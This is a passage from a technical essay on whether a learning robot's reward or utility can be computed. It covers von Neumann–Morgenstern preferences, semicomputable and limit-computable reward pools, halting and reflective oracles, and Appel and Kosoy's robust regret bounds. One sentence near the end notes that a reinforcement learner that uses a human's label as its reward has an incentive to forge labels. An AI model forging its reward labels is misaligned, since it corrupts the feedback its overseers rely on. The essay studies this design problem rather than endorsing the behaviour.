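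How much this weakens Demski's case depends on the robot's beliefs. In a world with finitely many states and known transition probabilities, a program can calculate the chance that a press ever occurs. With the universal prior, the robot can only approximate probabilities from below anyway. The chance that a press ever occurs is the sum of the chances that the first press comes at step 1, step 2 and so on, so the robot can approximate it from below too, and the uncomputable utility adds no further difficulty. The objection matters most for robots whose beliefs are computable but cover worlds that run arbitrary programs, such as a robot that considers all environments within a time limit.

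### Preferences that yield a computable utility function

Lopez-Wild starts from a person's preferences between gambles, which are probability distributions over outcomes. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that she ranks gambles by the expected value of some utility function if her preferences meet three conditions. She must be able to compare any two gambles consistently. Mixing both gambles with the same third one must not reverse her preference. No gamble may be infinitely better or worse than another. But when there are infinitely many outcomes, the theorem doesn't generally give a way to calculate the utility function.

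Lopez-Wild adds a condition that he calls "computable continuous". It has two parts:

- If a gamble is better than another, all gambles sufficiently close to it are better too, and the same holds for worse gambles.
- A simple gamble has finitely many outcomes from a fixed list, with fractions as probabilities. For each of these, one program can list all the strictly better gambles, as a series of regions, and another can list all the strictly worse ones.

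He proves that the person then has a computable utility function, which a program can derive from her preferences. It is unique except for its zero point and scale.

We assign utility 0 to a simple gamble $R$ and utility 1 to a better one, $S$. To find the utility of an outcome between them, the program compares it with gambles that give $S$ with probability $q$ and $R$ otherwise. If the program finds that the outcome is better than the gamble with $q = 0.60$ and worse than the one with $q = 0.61$, the outcome's utility is between 0.60 and 0.61. Trying more values of $q$ narrows the range. The program never has to recognize a tie, because it can always use values of $q$ just above and below the exact utility.

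Lopez-Wild also proves a partial converse for infinite logs whose entries come from a finite set. Any computable utility function on these logs gives preferences that meet all the conditions, so the conditions describe exactly the preferences that have a computable utility function. Whether the converse holds for all the spaces he considers is an open question.

Demski's preference meets von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions but not Lopez-Wild's. It ranks a log with no presses below a fair coin toss between that log and one with a press at step 1. A log with a million zeros and then a press is very close to the log with no presses, but it ranks above the coin toss. The theorem excludes the preference through a continuity condition, which Lopez-Wild justifies by his interest in computable agents. The theorem therefore doesn't show that the preference is irrational.

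The theorem also requires the person to compare every pair of gambles. Lopez-Wild reports that some critics think this is too hard for real people, or impossible when the options are incommensurable. A robot that observes only her choices can't determine her preferences unless it can identify which choices are mistakes. *Computable Qualitative Probability*, a companion paper by Lopez-Wild, addresses the corresponding problem for beliefs, where an agent judges only which events are more likely.

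### Semicomputable and limit-computable values

A designer who wants a pool that includes Demski's preference can't do it by adding uncomputable functions to the universal prior. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* points out that adding all uncomputable environments would make no difference, because their prior weight is zero. The same is true of uncomputable utility functions, so the designer has to weight them by some other kind of description, such as a program that only approximates the function.

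Lower semicomputable utility functions are the easiest extension. As with lower semicomputable rewards, a machine can list them and approximate their mixture from below. This pool includes "a press occurs at some time" but not "no press ever occurs". Adding $1-U$ for every $U$ with values between 0 and 1 would include both, but the mixture would then combine terms approximated from below with terms approximated from above, so it would be only limit computable.

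The pool also contains functions that have no best policy, and no general test can identify the discontinuous ones. For example, let the utility be 1 if a press occurs before program $p$ halts, and 0 otherwise. If $p$ halts, a fixed number of log entries determines the utility, so the function is continuous. If $p$ runs forever, a press at any time gives a utility of 1, and the function is discontinuous. Wyeth and Hutter assume continuity and leave utility functions at higher levels of uncomputability to future work.

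Limit-computable rewards are harder to handle. Hutter (2005) studied the same problem for prediction in *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence*, comparing seven classes of distributions and semimeasures to determine when a member of one class dominates every member of another. One lower semicomputable semimeasure dominates all the others. But no computable semimeasure dominates all computable distributions, and no limit-computable semimeasure dominates all limit-computable distributions. Of the classes he considered, the lower semicomputable semimeasures are therefore the largest with a universal predictor that is at least limit computable.

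His argument can be adapted to noisy labels. For any limit-computable learner, there is a limit-computable module that always returns a reward the learner considered unlikely, or at most about as likely as the alternative. A prior with positive weight on every limit-computable module exists mathematically, but no program can carry out the learning, even if it may keep revising its answers.

### Halting oracles

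In 1959, Joseph Shoenfield proved that a function of finite inputs is limit computable exactly when a machine with a halting oracle can compute it. With this oracle, a robot could use a prior that gives positive weight to the computable reward functions and no others. For rewards of 0 and 1, it could proceed as follows:

1. Number the histories $h_1, h_2, \dots$ and go through the list of all programs.
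2. To evaluate a program on $h_n$, ask the oracle whether it returns a reward on each of $h_1, \dots, h_n$.
3. If it does, use its reward for $h_n$. Otherwise, set the reward to 0.

A total program's rewards are unchanged. A partial program's rewards are set to 0 from the first history on which it fails onward, so only finitely many of them can be 1, and some ordinary program computes the resulting function. The list therefore contains exactly the computable functions. The diagonal argument does not contradict this, because computing the diagonal module requires the oracle.

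But a robot with a halting oracle has the same problem one level up, because it can't list exactly the reward functions that machines with halting oracles compute. To list them, it would need a stronger oracle that can tell whether programs that use a halting oracle halt.

A halting oracle, which nobody knows how to build, also solves the reviewer's example, because the robot can compute $\Omega$ by asking whether a search for halting programs with a given total weight ever ends. The robot still can't compute Demski's utility from an endless log, since it has to answer after reading finitely many entries.

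### Reflective oracles

Some values depend on what other agents would do. For example, a person might reward a robot's answer only if another robot of the same design would have given it too. To evaluate this reward, the first robot has to predict an agent as complex as itself, which may also be trying to predict the first robot.

The reflective oracles in Kusum's theorem can keep these predictions consistent. Such an oracle takes a fraction $p$, a program that may itself consult the oracle, and an input to that program. It answers yes if the program outputs 1 with probability above $p$, and no if the program outputs 0 with probability above $1-p$. Otherwise, it can answer at random.

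Suppose a module queries the oracle about whether its own probability of returning 1 is above 1/2, then returns 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability $q$, the module returns 1 with probability $1-q$. If $q$ were below 1/2, then $1-q$ would be above 1/2, so the oracle would always have to answer yes, making $q = 1$. If $q$ were above 1/2, the oracle would always have to answer no, making $q = 0$. The only consistent value is therefore $q = 1/2$, so a learner that gives the module a 50% chance of returning 1 is right.

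*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) uses these oracles for players who learn each other's strategies. It defines a class of strategies that contains every computable strategy, a mixture that dominates the class, and a best strategy for every reasonable prior over the class. A program can approximate a suitable oracle in the limit.

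A prior over reward modules can use the same construction. The designer doesn't have to remove partial programs, because the oracle's answers fill in the missing probabilities. But this doesn't add the halting module to the pool. If a program returns 1 when $p$ halts and nothing otherwise, the oracle must answer yes if $p$ halts, but can give any answer if it doesn't.

| Pool of reward functions | Possible prior | What the agent needs |
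|---|---|---|
| Exactly the computable ones | Positive weight on each, but no ordinary machine can list them | A halting oracle |
| Lower semicomputable | A machine can list them and approximate the mixture from below | A way to choose without upper bounds |
| Limit computable | Positive weight on each, but the mixture is not limit computable | An oracle for programs that use a halting oracle |
| Programs with a reflective oracle | Includes all such programs, and the mixture belongs to the class | A reflective oracle, which a program can approximate in the limit |

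*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* gives reflective oracles to agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. When two copies of such an agent play a prisoner's dilemma, each can treat its own choice as evidence about the other's, which makes cooperation reasonable.

Researchers disagree about how much reflective oracles have achieved. Wyeth and colleagues present their class as a general solution to the grain of truth problem, which is to find a rich class of strategies that includes the best strategies for learning within it. In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) acknowledge recent progress with reflective oracles but call the problem open, because they want a class that is both general and natural.

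### Hypotheses that describe part of the truth

All these pools still have to contain the right function. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) weakens this assumption by allowing hypotheses that leave part of the world unspecified. In one of its examples, fixed probabilities describe a household robot's own movements and the objects it handles fairly well, but a model of the people around it can only narrow down how they might behave.

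A model assigns each action a convex set of probability distributions over what the robot might observe. The model is true if the actual distribution always belongs to the set, even if an adversary chooses it anew at each step. An action's value under the model is its average reward in the worst case the model allows. The robot's regret is how much less total reward it gets than the best action guarantees.

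Several models can be true at once, and a robot with low regret on all of them earns at least roughly the highest reward that any of them guarantees. A designer can ensure that the pool contains a true model by including the model "anything can happen". But this model guarantees only the lowest possible reward, so it helps the robot little unless a more specific model is also true.

Appel and Kosoy's learner works like a betting market. Each model has some money and bets against the market's forecast whenever the forecast is outside the model's set. The forecasts keep the total money constant, so a true model can't keep winning forever, and the forecasts can't stay far from its set. With 1,000 models and a 5% chance of failure, the total error, measured as a squared distance, is at most $\ln(2 \times 1000/0.05) \approx 10.6$, however long the robot runs.

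A forecast can stay inside a true model's set and still be too optimistic about rewards. If an action earns at least 0.7 on average according to the model, a forecast of 0.9 is consistent with the model even if the action really earns 0.8. The market therefore includes a pessimistic bettor that profits when forecasts are too optimistic.

Appel and Kosoy prove that, for two kinds of model, regret over $T$ rounds grows in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$, apart from logarithmic factors. With a hundred times as many rounds, the average regret per round is about a tenth as large. The market method requires a finite list of models or a class that a finite list can approximate closely, which excludes the class of all computable reward functions. Appel and Kosoy's algorithms are also not efficient. Kosoy and Pathak found a polynomial-time algorithm for a special case in which each hypothesis is a set of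 linear equations relating the action to the average outcome. They also show that several slightly more general versions of the problem are NP-hard, so those versions probably have no efficient algorithm.

Both papers assume that the robot can calculate its reward from its action and observation. A designer could include the human's label in the observation and use it as the reward, but the robot would then be a reinforcement learner with an incentive to forge labels.

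Reward modules could also return ranges, though this option goes beyond these papers. With Demski's utilities rescaled to 1 and 0, a module could return 1 for every log with a press and the range from 0 to 1 for every log without one. This module is computable and correct for all logs, including infinite ones. A robot that maximizes the guaranteed value will press the button. If the person instead wants the button never to be pressed, the module returns 0 after a press and the range from 0 to 1 before. Pressing and not pressing then both guarantee only 0, so the robot has no reason to leave the button alone unless it also considers the best case.
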